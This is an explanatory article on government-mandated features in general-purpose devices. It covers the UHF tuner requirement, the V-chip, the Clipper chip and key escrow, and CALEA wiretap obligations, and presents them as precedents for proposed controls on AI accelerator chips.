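# Government-mandated controls built into general-purpose devices and their fate

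## What device mandates are and how governments impose them

A device mandate is a government requirement, or an agreement reached under government pressure, that a product contain a feature its buyer did not ask for. The feature may serve the police, a central bank, a film studio or a wider public policy. Many of the products are general-purpose devices, which owners put to many uses, such as computers, phones, printers, routers and cars. In the early 1960s the United States made television manufacturers fit a second tuner in every set. Since then governments have sought wiretap access in telephone networks, identifying marks on colour printouts, banknote detection in copiers, copy locks in video equipment and drunk-driver detection in cars.

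A device mandate requires manufacturers to build something into a product mainly for the benefit of people other than its owner. An electrical standard for toasters also adds parts that buyers did not request, but it protects the toaster's owner. A device mandate also differs from a duty on users. A law against counterfeiting restricts what people may do with a copier, and the police have to catch offenders afterwards, whereas a copier that detects banknotes stops the copy before anyone has committed a crime. Some cases are borderline, such as a car that will not start for a drunk driver, which protects both the driver and everyone else on the road.

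Some US legislators and researchers want AI accelerators, the chips built to train and run AI models, to have a built-in location check. Others have proposed universal compute controls, which would put limits or checks in all computing devices. Nobody knows whether controls designed for AI accelerators could be extended to every computer, and earlier device mandates are the closest thing to evidence.

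### The levers

The most direct way for a government to impose a device mandate is by statute. In 1996 the US Congress ordered television makers to build in the V-chip, a circuit that blocks programmes based on their rating. Often a legislature sets the goal and leaves the details to a regulator, which writes an agency rule with the force of law. In 2002 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American broadcasting and telecommunications, issued an agency rule requiring digital tuners in televisions.

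The FCC also controls equipment authorisation, the approval a radio device needs before anyone may sell it. Since phones, laptops and many cars now contain radios, a condition on that approval can affect a wide range of products. For instance, makers of Wi-Fi routers must show the FCC how they stop owners from retuning the radio outside its legal limits.

Governments can use export licences to control what companies sell abroad. In the 1990s, American software companies sold weakened encryption abroad because they could not readily get licences for the strong version. Governments can also use their own purchases to influence the market. The Clinton administration hoped that federal orders for telephones with the Clipper chip, an encryption chip whose keys the government could obtain, would make the chip the commercial standard.

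Governments can also pressure an industry into a private agreement, which may involve no law. Officials make a request, and the companies agree after considering what might follow a refusal. Television executives at first opposed rating their programmes, but they met President Clinton on 29 February 1996 and consented because of political pressure, according to *The V-Chip and TV Ratings* (Figliola, 2011), a report written for Congress's research service. Such an agreement is not legally binding, but it is hard to challenge in court because there is no rule for a judge to strike down.

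In the United States, courts can strike down an agency rule that exceeds the powers Congress has given the agency. The FCC defended a copy-control mandate for digital television receivers by arguing that it had broad authority over equipment used with radio and wire transmissions, even in areas it had never regulated. Edwards (2005), in *American Library Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, rejected this argument for the federal appeals court in Washington. Borrowing a phrase from the Supreme Court, the judge wrote that the FCC "literally has no power to act" until Congress confers some. The court struck down the mandate without deciding whether it was a good idea.

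### The technical ideas

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key, a long secret number, can read it. Each extra binary digit, or bit, in the key doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper has to try. A 40-bit key has 2^40 possible values, about 1.1 trillion, and a computer can try them all. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10^38, far too many to search. Anyone who already has a copy of the key can read the data without searching, so debates about encryption policy tend to focus on who keeps the keys.

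Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that runs its hardware. Many mandated features exist only in firmware, so an owner who can replace the firmware can remove them. Manufacturers prevent this by signing the firmware. In simplified terms, the maker computes a signature from the finished code, using a private key kept inside the company, and attaches it. The device contains a matching public key, which it uses at startup to check the signature against the code. If malware or the owner has altered even one bit, the check fails and the code does not run. The public key cannot produce signatures, so an owner who extracts it from the device still cannot sign modified firmware.

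A determined owner can still attack the hardware by probing the chip for secrets or disturbing its power supply during the check. Tamper resistance is design that makes such attacks harder, though not impossible. Examples include a wire mesh over the circuit and memory that wipes itself when someone opens the case.

The other two ideas are economic. A chokepoint is a stage of supply with so few firms that a government can reach nearly every device by regulating them. If only three companies make a part that every printer needs, a government can regulate those three and ignore the hundreds that assemble or sell printers. The installed base is the devices already in use, which a rule on new products does not affect. It turns over only as fast as people replace what they own. Unusually good figures on that rate exist for American television sets.

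### The All-Channel Receiver Act of 1962

Television is a useful first example because its mandates caused little lasting trouble. American stations first broadcast on what became twelve very-high-frequency (VHF) channels. In 1952 the FCC opened seventy more in the ultra-high-frequency (UHF) band and put 1,433 of its 2,002 planned stations there. Webbink, an economist, explains in *The Impact of UHF Promotion* (1970) that most sets had no UHF tuner, so UHF stations drew small audiences and little advertising, and that buyers had no reason to pay extra for a tuner with so few stations on the air. The number of commercial UHF stations fell from 121 in 1954 to 75 in 1960.

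The FCC was already testing another approach: making some cities all-UHF so that residents would have to buy new equipment. Viewers and station owners in those cities protested, and their representatives in Congress supported them. Requiring a UHF tuner in every new set spread the cost across the country and let VHF stations keep their channels.

Manufacturers disliked the proposed legislation, which their trade association called "arbitrary" and "unconstitutional", according to Electronic Design's *EIA Condemns FCC Plans To Pick TV Receiving Channels*. The association had some reason to worry, because the original bill would have let the FCC set "minimum performance standards" for all televisions. One congressman warned against letting the agency dictate colour, picture-tube size or speakers, according to Tamm (1980), in *Electronic Industries Association Consumer Electronics Group v. Federal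 Communications Commission*. Congress struck the phrase, and the final text let the FCC require only that sets be "capable of adequately receiving" all television channels.

President Kennedy signed the Act in July 1962, and under it the FCC made a binding rule for every set shipped after 30 April 1964. Installation in new sets followed more or less automatically. Homes were slower:

| Year | Share of television homes with a UHF set |
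|---|---|
| 1962 | about 7% |
| 1964 | 9.6% |
| 1966 | 27.6% |
| 1967 | 42.1% |
| 1969 | 54.9% |

So five years after the deadline, with the rule covering all new sets, not much more than half of homes had the tuner.

It is less clear whether the tuners helped UHF broadcasting. Commercial UHF stations rose from 88 in 1964 to 182 in 1970, but Webbink doubted that the law caused much of the increase, because VHF channels were running out and new stations increasingly had to use UHF anyway. The share of UHF stations reporting a profit fell from 57.3 per cent in 1962 to 44.9 per cent in 1968, though some of the later stations were too new to expect one. At an estimated $10 or more per set, consumers had paid about $550 million for the tuners by 1968, or some $6 million for each additional UHF station, while a small black-and-white station cost about $0.3 million to build. Webbink concluded that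 a direct subsidy would have worked better and cost less. The figures seem to support that conclusion, although Webbink reached it before most of the old sets had gone out of use, and a subsidy would have had to appear openly in the federal budget.

The tuners were often poor as well. In 1962 the FCC's chairman, Newton Minow, had warned that manufacturers might ship sets with "only the barest capability" for UHF. More than a decade later, the average UHF tuner added 14 to 18 decibels of noise to the picture signal, compared with 6 to 8 for VHF. Each 10 decibels represents a tenfold increase. The FCC had to keep adding requirements. Commissioner Quello listed "detent tuning", a dial that clicks into place at each channel, among the measures that followed the Act. In 1978 the FCC ordered manufacturers to reduce UHF noise to 14 decibels and later to 12, a level it admitted current sets could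 not reach. The appeals court threw out the 12-decibel limit in 1980. Judge Tamm held that the FCC could raise its standards as technology improved, but that Congress had not authorized it to require performance beyond existing technology.

Forty years after the Act, the FCC used the same clause again. Broadcasters were moving to digital signals, and the agency concluded that manufacturers were not adding digital tuners voluntarily on a schedule that would meet Congress's target, as its notice in the Federal Register (2002) explains. It ordered them in by stages between July 2004 and July 2007, largest screens first. The industry sued, arguing that Congress in 1962 had only UHF in mind. Roberts (2003), in *Consumer Electronics Association v. Federal Communications Commission*, found nothing in the text to limit it that way: Congress had written "all frequencies", and courts should read broad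 language broadly. (At the time courts also deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, in an opinion by the same John Roberts, by then Chief Justice.)

A columnist complained in TV Technology's *Final Thought* that the required broadcast tuner did nothing for cable or satellite service, to which about 86 per cent of television households already subscribed. Federal regulations in the eCFR still require manufacturers to build receivers that can pick up every channel allocated to digital broadcasting.

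### The V-chip of 1996

Congress mandated the V-chip in the Telecommunications Act of 1996 so that parents could block violent or sexual programmes. Broadcasters sent each programme's rating as data on line 21 of the analogue signal, which was outside the visible picture and also carried closed captions. The chip blocked nothing until a parent entered a password and chose which ratings to block. When a programme had one of those ratings, the television muted the sound, blanked the picture and removed the captions.

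The FCC's *Technical Requirements To Enable Blocking of Video Programming Based on Program Ratings* (1998) required manufacturers to include the V-chip in half of their television models with screens of 13 inches or more by July 1999, and in all of them by January 2000. The FCC had proposed earlier dates but delayed them after manufacturers explained that a new set takes 18 to 24 months to design. The rule also covered personal computers with a screen of that size and a television tuner, but not computers that received video over the internet. In CBS News' *V-Chips For The Next Generation*, an industry spokesman put the added cost at perhaps $5 to $20 a set.

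Congress made the chip compulsory but left ratings voluntary, although the chip could not work without them. If the industry did not devise a rating system acceptable to the FCC within a year, the FCC could draw up its own. The executives who had gone to see Clinton produced a system by December 1996, then revised it the next year after parents' groups and members of Congress complained that it did not explain why a programme had received its rating.

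Installation of the V-chip went smoothly, but few parents used it. The Kaiser Family Foundation's *Few Parents Use V-Chip to Block TV Sex and Violence* (2001) reports a survey of 800 parents, taken about a year and a half after the chip became standard. Forty per cent owned a set with a V-chip, but 53 per cent of those owners did not know it. Of the owners who did know, 36 per cent had programmed it. Only about 7 per cent of all parents were therefore using the chip, although most said that sex and violence on television worried them a great deal. Figliola reports that the figure had reached 15 per cent by Kaiser's 2004 survey, and that most parents who had tried the chip found it useful. Civil-liberties groups and free-market think tanks questioned the chip's legality in the early years, but their opposition faded, probably because the chip does nothing unless its owner turns it on.

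The ratings have since become contentious again. In April the FCC (2026) asked for comment on whether children's programmes with gender-identity themes should carry a different rating or a description, and whether the public knows that the V-chip exists. Markey (2026), the senator who wrote the House version of the V-chip law, replied in June that the agency was turning a parental-control tool into "a culture-war weapon". He added that Congress had never let the FCC compel anyone to adopt a ratings system, even one of the agency's own. The FCC had announced no decision when Cord Cutters News published *The FCC is Reviewing TV Ratings and How Children's Programs are Rated* that month. The site expected any changes to be recommendations to the industry.

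## The Clipper chip and government-held encryption keys

The Clinton administration announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls, on 16 April 1993. With every call, the chip also transmitted the data US officials needed to decrypt it. Users could not switch this feature off, whereas parents could leave the V-chip off. This arrangement is called key escrow, in which a copy of an encryption key, or the means to recover it, is kept where the state can obtain it. No law required anyone to make or buy Clipper products. The government asked manufacturers to adopt the chip, bought devices containing it and restricted exports of the alternatives, but it had abandoned the effort by the end of the decade.

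### AT&T's telephone device

In 1992 AT&T announced the TSD-3600, a box that plugged between a telephone's handset and its base. If both people on a call had one, they could press a button to make the boxes agree on a secret key for that call (the session key) and encrypt the conversation with it. The boxes used the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a published cipher with a 56-bit key, which the police had no practical way to break during a wiretap. In *Clipper Encryption*, FBI director Sessions (1993) told the White House that AT&T would have made 10,000 of the boxes by April.

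The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, had designed a replacement for DES. Matt Blaze, then a young cryptographer at AT&T, recalls in *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance* (2011) that the agency drew up the plan hurriedly after learning of AT&T's product. But Podesta, a White House aide, told industry and privacy groups in July 1993 that the chip's design contract dated from late 1991, so the work had probably begun before AT&T had anything to sell.

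FBI officials wanted AT&T to switch chips as soon as possible. In a December 1992 FBI memo, *Use of the Clipper Chip in AT&T TSD 3600 During Phase II*, one of them advised Sessions to make a last attempt to get approval from the outgoing Bush White House. The official worried that news of an "exploitable" chip might come out during the presidential transition and push Clinton's team to disavow it. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, obtained copies of both FBI papers, with long passages blacked out, under the Freedom of Information Act and posted them in *The Clipper Papers*.

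The first Clipper product came from a private agreement between the government and AT&T. AT&T recalled its DES boxes, which the police could not wiretap, and announced a Clipper model on the same day that the government announced the chip. In return, the government promised to buy a large number of the new model.

### The chip and its keys

Clipper encrypted calls with Skipjack, an NSA cipher that scrambles data 64 bits at a time using an 80-bit key. The key is 24 bits longer than a DES key, so there are about 16.8 million times as many possible keys. The NSA kept Skipjack secret because anyone who knew how it worked could have built it into a product without the escrow. The government let five outside experts examine the cipher, and they found no significant risk that someone could break it by a shortcut.

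Because Skipjack was secret, it also had to be confined to tamper-resistant hardware. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, adopted the design as a federal standard in February 1994. NIST's *Approval of Federal Information Processing Standards Publication 185, Escrowed Encryption Standard (EES)* (1994) includes an estimate that a specialised laboratory would need one to four years and $1 million to $4 million to break into the chip.

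Each Clipper chip contained a 32-bit chip number, an 80-bit unit key of its own and an 80-bit family key that all the chips shared. The unit key's only purpose was to let the government recover the session keys that encrypted conversations.

*Key Escrowing Today*, by Dorothy Denning and Miles Smid, describes how the chips were programmed. Denning was one of the programme's five outside reviewers, and Smid managed the escrow system at NIST. A contractor programmed about 120 chips an hour in a secure room in California. Officers from two escrow agencies had to be present, and if one needed to step out, everyone had to leave.

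For each chip, a computer generated the unit key and a random number of the same length, which became the first share. It made the second share by comparing the key with the first share bit by bit, writing 0 where they matched and 1 where they differed. For example, if a four-bit key is 1011 and the first share is 0110, the second share is 1101. Comparing the two shares the same way gives 1011, the original key. Neither share is useful alone, because it is consistent with every possible key. Each agency took one set of shares on floppy disks and stored the disks in safes that needed two people to open.

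The White House had promised two "independent" key holders. It chose NIST, which was also running the programme, and a division of the Treasury, both parts of the executive branch. Some commenters on the standard had objected that the government could not act as an independent escrow agent. Splitting the key between them protected against a dishonest official or a burglary at one site, but not against the administration deciding to misuse the system.

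The unit key mattered because of the Law Enforcement Access Field, a 128-bit block that each chip sent before a conversation began:

| Part of the field | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Session key, encrypted with the unit key | 80 bits | Gives the call's key to anyone who has the unit key |
| Chip number | 32 bits | Tells investigators which unit key to request |
| Checksum | 16 bits | Lets the receiving chip test whether the field is valid |

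The chip encrypted the whole field again with the family key before sending it. The people on the call gained nothing from the field, since their devices had already agreed on the session key. To stop users from leaving it out, the designers built the receiving chip so that it could not decrypt anything until it received a field with a valid checksum.

### A wiretapped call

If the FBI had a court order to listen to a suspected drug dealer who owned one of the boxes, agents would take the order to the telephone company, which would route a copy of the line to a monitoring site. The agents would hear noise there, so they would pass the signal through a "decrypt processor", a personal computer with a special circuit board. It would use the family key to open the access field and display the chip number.

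At this point the agents knew which chip was in use but could not decrypt the conversation. They would send both escrow agencies a certificate with the chip number, the legal authority for the wiretap and its duration. A government lawyer would confirm that the wiretap was lawful. Two officers from each agency would then take the right disks from the safes and carry copies of the key shares to the monitoring site by hand.

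The processor combined the shares into the unit key, used the unit key to decrypt the session key, and used the session key to decrypt the conversation. One unit key was enough to decrypt both sides of a call, because both boxes used the same session key. Agents could also decrypt calls they had recorded while waiting for the disks, and then follow new calls almost live. When the court order expired, they had to erase the unit key and send confirmation to both agencies.

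NIST planned to automate the process and cut the time from certificate to plaintext to two hours. As of mid-1994, the agencies had not released any keys for a real wiretap.

Many of these safeguards were office procedures that the chip did not enforce. One organisation pointed out that anyone who obtained a device's unit key could decrypt all of its past and future encrypted communications. NIST replied that procedures for handling unit keys were outside the scope of the standard, and that designers could add technical limits to later chips.

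### Voluntary adoption

Clinton's directive, summarised in the White House's *Public Encryption Management* (1993), had the Attorney General "request" that manufacturers of encrypted communications hardware install the chip. NIST described use of the standard as "totally voluntary", even for federal agencies. Podesta said the administration would not propose any law to limit encryption.

He was also frank about how a voluntary scheme was supposed to spread. Private buyers had often adopted security products created by government orders and standards, and he saw little sense in the government promoting products that would defeat its own wiretaps. He conceded that people determined to avoid wiretaps would buy something else or encrypt their calls twice, but he expected the "vast majority" to choose Clipper because it would be strong, easy to use and widely available. The argument has some force,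 since many criminals use whatever telephone is at hand. But it depended on Clipper becoming the ordinary choice, which a voluntary scheme could not guarantee.

Government purchases did not make the Clipper chip the usual choice. The FBI proposed to buy 9,000 of AT&T's telephone security devices at about $1,000 each, using a fund of assets seized from criminals. NIST estimated that the escrow system would cost $14 million to set up and $16 million a year to run. AT&T was the only company that ever made a full product with the chip, and the government was the only major customer. According to *Inside AT&T TSD-3600E Telephone Security Device (Clipper Chip)*, Blaze's notes on the hardware, most of the devices the government bought sat unopened in storage for more than ten years.

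Export controls gave the government more leverage. American law treated encryption as a munition, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad and could rarely get one for a key longer than 40 bits. Many companies did not want to maintain two versions of a product, so they also sold the weaker one in the United States, where the rule did not apply. The controls were looser for escrowed products, which by 1994 companies could export to most customers after an initial review.

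Few people outside government liked the proposal. NIST received 320 responses, of which two were favourable, according to *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015), a history by researchers at a think tank that favours strong encryption. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which campaigned against Clipper, had collected and forwarded 225 of the responses, so they were not a random sample. A CNN/Time poll in March 1994 found 80 per cent of Americans opposed. Even AT&T was among the 26 computer companies that criticised the plan through their trade association.

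In 1994 Blaze found that the checksum in the access field was too short to enforce escrow against the device's own user. The New York Times put the story at the top of its front page. Denning and Smid replied that the flaw was not a practical problem for live telephone calls and that later hardware would correct it.

Kehl and colleagues call the discovery Clipper's "final death blow". Blaze thinks his paper may have hastened the end, but that escrow would have failed even with a perfect chip. A growing database of everyone's keys would have been a very attractive target for other eavesdroppers. Encryption was also becoming software that cost almost nothing to copy, while Clipper required buyers to pay for special hardware. He doubts the market would ever have accepted that, even if people had trusted the government with the keys.

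### Key recovery

The administration dropped the chip but continued to pursue key escrow. From 1994 it promoted "commercial key escrow", in which software companies would build escrow into their products and government-certified private firms would hold the keys. In return, the government would allow exports of products with keys of up to 64 bits. Critics called the successive versions Clipper II and Clipper III.

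By July 1996 officials preferred the term "key recovery". Bruce McConnell, who helped lead the administration's working group on encryption, later said they marketed it as something everyone would want, because people lose their keys. By this reasoning, businesses would need a way to recover their data anyway, and the only question was who should hold the spare key.

*A Milestone in Encryption Control*, by Jarvis and Martin, describes an incentive that Vice President Gore added that October. For two years, companies that promised to build key recovery into later products could export 56-bit encryption, which has 65,536 times as many possible keys as 40-bit encryption. The licences lasted six months at a time, and a company that made no progress could lose its licence. After the two years, companies could export encryption above 40 bits only in products with key recovery.

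Eleven companies, including Apple, IBM and Hewlett-Packard, formed an alliance to develop key recovery technology, and membership grew to more than fifty. It isn't clear how many of them sincerely supported the effort. Jim Bidzos, who ran RSA Data Security, an encryption company in the alliance, wrote in the New York Times in September 1997 that key recovery was like giving the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives. He later recalled that some members wanted to help, while others did not want to turn down a government proposal.

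Outside experts meanwhile advised against the whole approach. In a 1996 report ordered by Congress, the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, concluded that the advantages of widespread encryption outweighed the disadvantages. It recommended that no law bar any form of encryption within the United States, and that the government relax export controls step by step without abolishing them. The next year about a dozen prominent cryptographers, including Blaze, argued that key recovery on the scale the police wanted would make systems less secure and more expensive, and that nobody yet knew how to build it safely.

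American officials also failed to win an international endorsement of key recovery, which could work across borders only if other countries ran compatible systems. They sought support from the OECD, an organisation of 29 mostly rich countries. France backed them, and so did Britain until its government changed in 1997. Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland objected on civil-liberties grounds. The guidelines that the OECD adopted in 1997 did not endorse escrow. That October the European Commission rejected it outright, warning that people who feared monitoring might prefer to stay in the "anonymous off-line world".

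The government then relaxed the export rules in stages. Clinton had already moved most commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of civilian goods in late 1996. Officials later raised the permitted key lengths and dropped the demand for key recovery. In September 1999 the White House lifted nearly all restrictions on exporting retail encryption products, regardless of key length. The Clipper standard remained in place until October 2015, when NIST withdrew it and five other standards as obsolete. NIST's *Announcing the Withdrawal of Six (6) Federal Information Processing Standards (FIPS)* (2015) records a single comment, from an industry group that welcomed the withdrawal.

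### Why the policy failed

Clipper had so many opponents that almost any of them could claim to have defeated it. Jarvis and Martin tried to determine who was responsible by asking people who had been involved. They approached 55 people and list 11 whom they interviewed by video in early 2021, asking each the same questions. The group included two former NSA officials, two people from the Clinton administration, industry lobbyists, privacy campaigners and Denning, who had advised the FBI.

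Only eleven people were interviewed, none of them a cabinet member, and most of those approached did not take part. The interviewees were recalling events from about 25 years earlier, some under secrecy rules and most with a reputation to protect. Still, they came from opposing sides, so the points on which they agreed deserve some weight.

Officials mostly dismissed the idea that free encryption software had made escrow pointless. The best-known program, Pretty Good Privacy, spread around the world after its release in 1991, but even its admirers found it very hard to use. McConnell called it "background noise" in policy discussions. Stewart Baker, the NSA's top lawyer from 1992 to 1994, said that the agency expected small developers to make mistakes it could exploit, and would happily have left them alone if large companies had stayed out of encryption. The cryptographers' technical criticism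 probably mattered more than their software. One campaigner, Jim Dempsey, said that their 1997 paper on the risks of key escrow stopped officials from simply asking the public to trust them.

The courts are a harder case. Three people had challenged the export rules as a violation of free speech:

- Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program. In 1996 a federal judge in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional restraint on it. She later ruled against the Commerce Department's version of the rules too, but the government won a delay while it appealed.
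- Phil Karn, an engineer, asked to export a cryptography textbook along with a disk of the code printed in it. The State Department allowed the book and refused the disk. A judge in Washington dismissed his suit in 1996, calling the matter a political question.
- Peter Junger, a law professor, sued in 1996 for the right to teach and publish encryption code without a licence when foreign students might be in the class.

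According to Jarvis and Martin, the government abandoned escrow in about late 1997, before any of these cases had produced a final ruling against it. McConnell said the papers sent to the President never mentioned the cases as relevant to escrow. Richard George, a former technical director at the NSA, disagreed and called the rulings the main reason the government abandoned escrow, though he also spoke of a broader public revolt over privacy. McConnell was much closer to the decision, but the Justice Department, which reviewed the papers, may have preferred not to draw attention to its defeats.

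Congress passed none of the encryption bills before it, whether they favoured escrow or would have loosened encryption controls. An earlier study, from 2003, argued that the White House gave way because Congress was about to force it to. The interviewees put little weight on this explanation. But the influence of Congress is difficult to separate from that of industry, since McConnell also said that companies had been very effective at building support in Congress.

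Jarvis and Martin judge that the companies' fear of losing foreign customers was decisive. By 1993 a software trade group had counted 143 foreign encryption products against 133 American ones. Microsoft and its allies argued that no foreign buyer would choose a product whose keys the US government could obtain. McConnell, Denning and William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, all named industry as a major reason for the retreat, and none of them had an obvious motive to exaggerate its influence. Reinsch said everybody understood that "it wouldn't work if the companies didn't want to make it work". He also thought it better for US intelligence if foreigners bought American encryption, which officials would at least know something about. Only George thought industry had little influence.

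This explanation seems to be the best supported, but it concerns what officials believed, and they may have been wrong about the market. Baker said that "nobody looked too closely" at the companies' claim. He suggested that the keys for a product sold in Turkey could have been held there, under Turkish court orders. No one tried to make this work, and no one was going to consult the NSA about what customers wanted. His proposal would have been complicated, since it required a trustworthy key holder in every country and some rule for calls between countries. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI accelerators, now cites Clipper as a warning against building controls into its own chips.

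Baker thought that privacy groups and industry's fears about foreign markets ended escrow together, and he was not sure that the groups would have prevailed on privacy alone. "Silicon Valley plus the privacy community usually wins," he said. More than fifty companies were willing to discuss key recovery in exchange for export licences, which suggests that industry's objection depended partly on what the government offered in return. Denning said more bluntly that companies wanted relief from the export rules, not escrow. As foreign encryption spread, the government had less reason to keep those rules, which were its main bargaining tool.

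She added that the FBI had not been having much trouble with encryption. Figures for the following decade support her. Blaze reports that investigators met encryption in six of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010, and that it did not keep them from the evidence in any of the six. They could usually get the text, or the keys, from a computer at one end. This was before phone makers began encrypting their products by default in 2014, and Baker maintains that the harm the NSA predicted is only now arriving. Governments still demand access, as Britain's recent order to Apple shows. The NSA had turned to secret methods, and documents that its former contractor Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 describe a programme to insert weaknesses into commercial encryption products. The FBI had more success with the telephone companies, which Congress ordered in 1994 to build wiretap access into their networks.

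## Wiretap capability in telephone networks

The US *Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (1994), known as CALEA, requires telephone companies to build their networks so that the police can tap them. This function, which engineers call lawful intercept, delivers a target's communications to the authorities under a legal order. CALEA is still in force. It applies to the companies' networks and adds nothing to customers' telephones.

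Officers with a court order could once tap a line by attaching wires to a terminal post. By the mid-1990s they needed experts from the telephone company, according to *The Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2006), an audit by the Department of Justice's Office of the Inspector General. In April 1994 the FBI gave Congress a list of 183 cases in which new technology had hampered electronic surveillance. In 54 of them a cellular network could not handle enough taps at once. Others involved speed dialling, voicemail or call forwarding. The list came from an informal survey by the FBI, which wanted Congress to pass the Act, so it is weak evidence of how common the problem was.

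Federal law already required carriers to help with authorised wiretaps, but it was unsettled whether they also had to design their networks to make wiretaps possible. CALEA required them to do so and gave them four years to comply.

### A court order in practice

When a judge authorises detectives to tap a mobile phone, the detectives send the order to the carrier, and a carrier employee has to turn the tap on. Section 105 of CALEA requires this "affirmative intervention" for any interception on the carrier's switching premises, so the police cannot start such a tap remotely by themselves. Some carriers hire an outside company to manage intercepts.

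The employee enters the suspect's number into the switch, a specialised computer that connects calls. When the suspect next makes or receives a call, the switch connects it as usual and also copies it. The switch must copy only the suspect's communications.

The copy contains the conversation and call-identifying information, such as the number the suspect dialled. If the judge had approved only a pen register, which records outgoing numbers, the carrier would send the numbers without the conversation and could not add the suspect's location beyond what the telephone number reveals.

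The carrier then sends the copy to the police in a format they can transmit over their own leased lines to a monitoring room, which may be in another city. The suspect should notice nothing. If the suspect travels and another company's network takes over the call, the first carrier must tell the police which company now has it.

Encryption can defeat a wiretap. A carrier has to decrypt a call only if it supplied the encryption and holds the information needed to undo it. If the suspect installed an encryption app from someone else, the carrier meets its obligation by delivering the scrambled data to the detectives.

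### The bargain

Carriers and manufacturers received substantial concessions in return. Congress authorised $500 million to modify equipment that carriers had installed by 1 January 1995. If the government did not pay to modify an old switch, the law treated that switch as compliant until the carrier replaced it or significantly upgraded it. Carriers generally had to pay for newer equipment themselves, but they could ask the FCC to find that compliance was not "reasonably achievable". If the FCC agreed and the government declined to cover the extra cost, the carrier did not have to make that equipment comply.

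CALEA also let industry write the technical standards. A carrier that follows a published standard from an industry body counts as compliant, which lawyers call a safe harbour. Anyone who thinks the standard is deficient can ask the FCC to write a better one. Manufacturers must supply the necessary features in reasonable time and at a reasonable price, but CALEA does not let law enforcement require a specific design or forbid a new service.

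CALEA excluded private networks and "information services", which in 1994 included email and online publishing. It also exempted encryption, so it did not help the officials promoting Clipper.

Enforcement was weak too. Only a court can order a carrier to comply, and only if the police have no other reasonable way to carry out the interception. A carrier that defies such an order risks a penalty of up to $10,000 a day.

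### What the money bought

Congress and a few federal agencies eventually put $499.6 million into the fund, almost exactly the authorised sum. But the first deposit came in the 1997 fiscal year, and about $397 million arrived in fiscal years 2000 and 2001, after the original deadline of October 1998 had passed. A follow-up audit, the DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Implementation of the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act* (2008), gives the final accounts:

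| Use of the fund, 1997–2007 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Software licences from switch manufacturers | $451.7 million |
| Installing, activating and testing the software | $7.5 million |
| Money Congress took back in 2007 | $40.3 million |
| Balance at the end of 2007 | $5,037 |

The FBI, which ran the fund, bought nationwide software licences from the companies that made the switches, including Nortel, Lucent, Motorola and Siemens, rather than reimbursing carriers one at a time. A handful of agreements with these manufacturers could give carriers across the country the software at no charge. The FBI bargained the manufacturers down from their opening prices, but they would not reveal their costs, and the auditors never determined whether the government had paid a fair price.

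Carriers could hold a licence for CALEA software without activating it. In 2006, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI estimated that only 10 to 20 per cent of switches for wired telephones had working CALEA software, compared with about 50 per cent of mobile switches from before 1995 and 90 per cent of later ones. Nobody could check these estimates, because carriers had no duty to report and even the FCC did not know how many carriers existed.

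The auditors also interviewed carriers, all of which said that every switch they had installed since 1995 was compliant. Of the 4,135 older wired switches in the sample, 1,624 were compliant. Several carriers were waiting for the FBI to pay before they activated the rest. The FBI settled with two of them for a total of $4.5 million, or roughly $2,500 a switch, and ended talks with another that had initially asked for $170 million.

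In a December 2005 FBI survey, carriers said that 1,530 of their 3,858 switches could not produce a compliant wiretap, according to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General. On 1,210 of those switches, the software was installed and running, but the carrier had not trained its staff to use it or had otherwise failed to make it available.

The delay probably did less harm than these figures suggest, because almost 90 per cent of interceptions by then were on mobile networks, where compliance was much better. The auditors questioned whether the FBI should spend any more on wired switches.

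### The fight over the standard

The auditors blamed the slow start mainly on a dispute over the technical standard. The FBI published its list of requirements in June 1996. In December 1997 an industry group issued its own standard, J-STD-025, which adopted many of them but left out nine capabilities the FBI wanted, known as the "punch list". One was the ability to capture digits a suspect presses after a call connects. Those digits could be a second telephone number, reached through a calling card, but they could also be a bank account PIN.

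The Justice Department asked the FCC to overrule the industry, and in August 1999 the FCC ordered carriers to provide six of the nine. Carriers and manufacturers appealed, and in 2000 the appeals court in Washington sent four of the six back to the FCC. In April 2002 the FCC again required those four and set a deadline that June, by which time the standard was nearly four years late.

Meanwhile the FCC kept granting extensions. About 1,400 carriers applied for one in 2000 and about 400 in 2004. The FBI complained about the delays, but it had supported the applications of carriers that gave it a schedule and did not delay work in the places that mattered most to investigators.

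By 2006 the government had never sued a carrier under CALEA. An industry representative took this as proof that no carrier's failure had ever cost the police important evidence. The FBI replied that it had no one to sue, since the law exempted old equipment and carriers had extensions for their new equipment. Local police said they did not bother to seek a court order for a wiretap they knew the carrier could not perform. One official said that a hearing against a carrier would take three months, when the tap was needed at once.

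FBI officials also disliked having only one vote in each standards group, where companies could easily outvote them. In 2003 the FBI stopped actively helping to write a standard for wireless data. Some carriers adopted the finished standard anyway, because no other official standard existed. The companies thought the safe harbour was working as Congress had written it.

### Broadband and internet telephony

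By 2004 people were moving their calls to the internet, where CALEA arguably did not apply. The Justice Department, the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration asked the FCC to extend it, and the FCC received about 650 comments on the idea.

In August 2005, the FCC agreed to extend CALEA to broadband providers that own their networks and to internet telephone services that can both call and receive calls from ordinary telephone numbers. It relied on a clause in CALEA that lets it treat a company as a telecommunications carrier if the company's service replaces "a substantial portion" of local telephone service and covering it is in the public interest. The companies had 18 months to comply. The extension did not cover services that connect people directly over the internet without using the telephone network.

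One objection to the extension was that Congress had exempted information services, and the FCC had long treated internet access as one for other purposes. An FCC official told Congress in 2004 that an "irreconcilable tension" could arise if one clause of the law covered a company and another exempted it. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, argued that the extension would raise prices and push innovation abroad. Even the DOJ's auditors, who wanted the police to have the capability, thought Congress should clarify the law.

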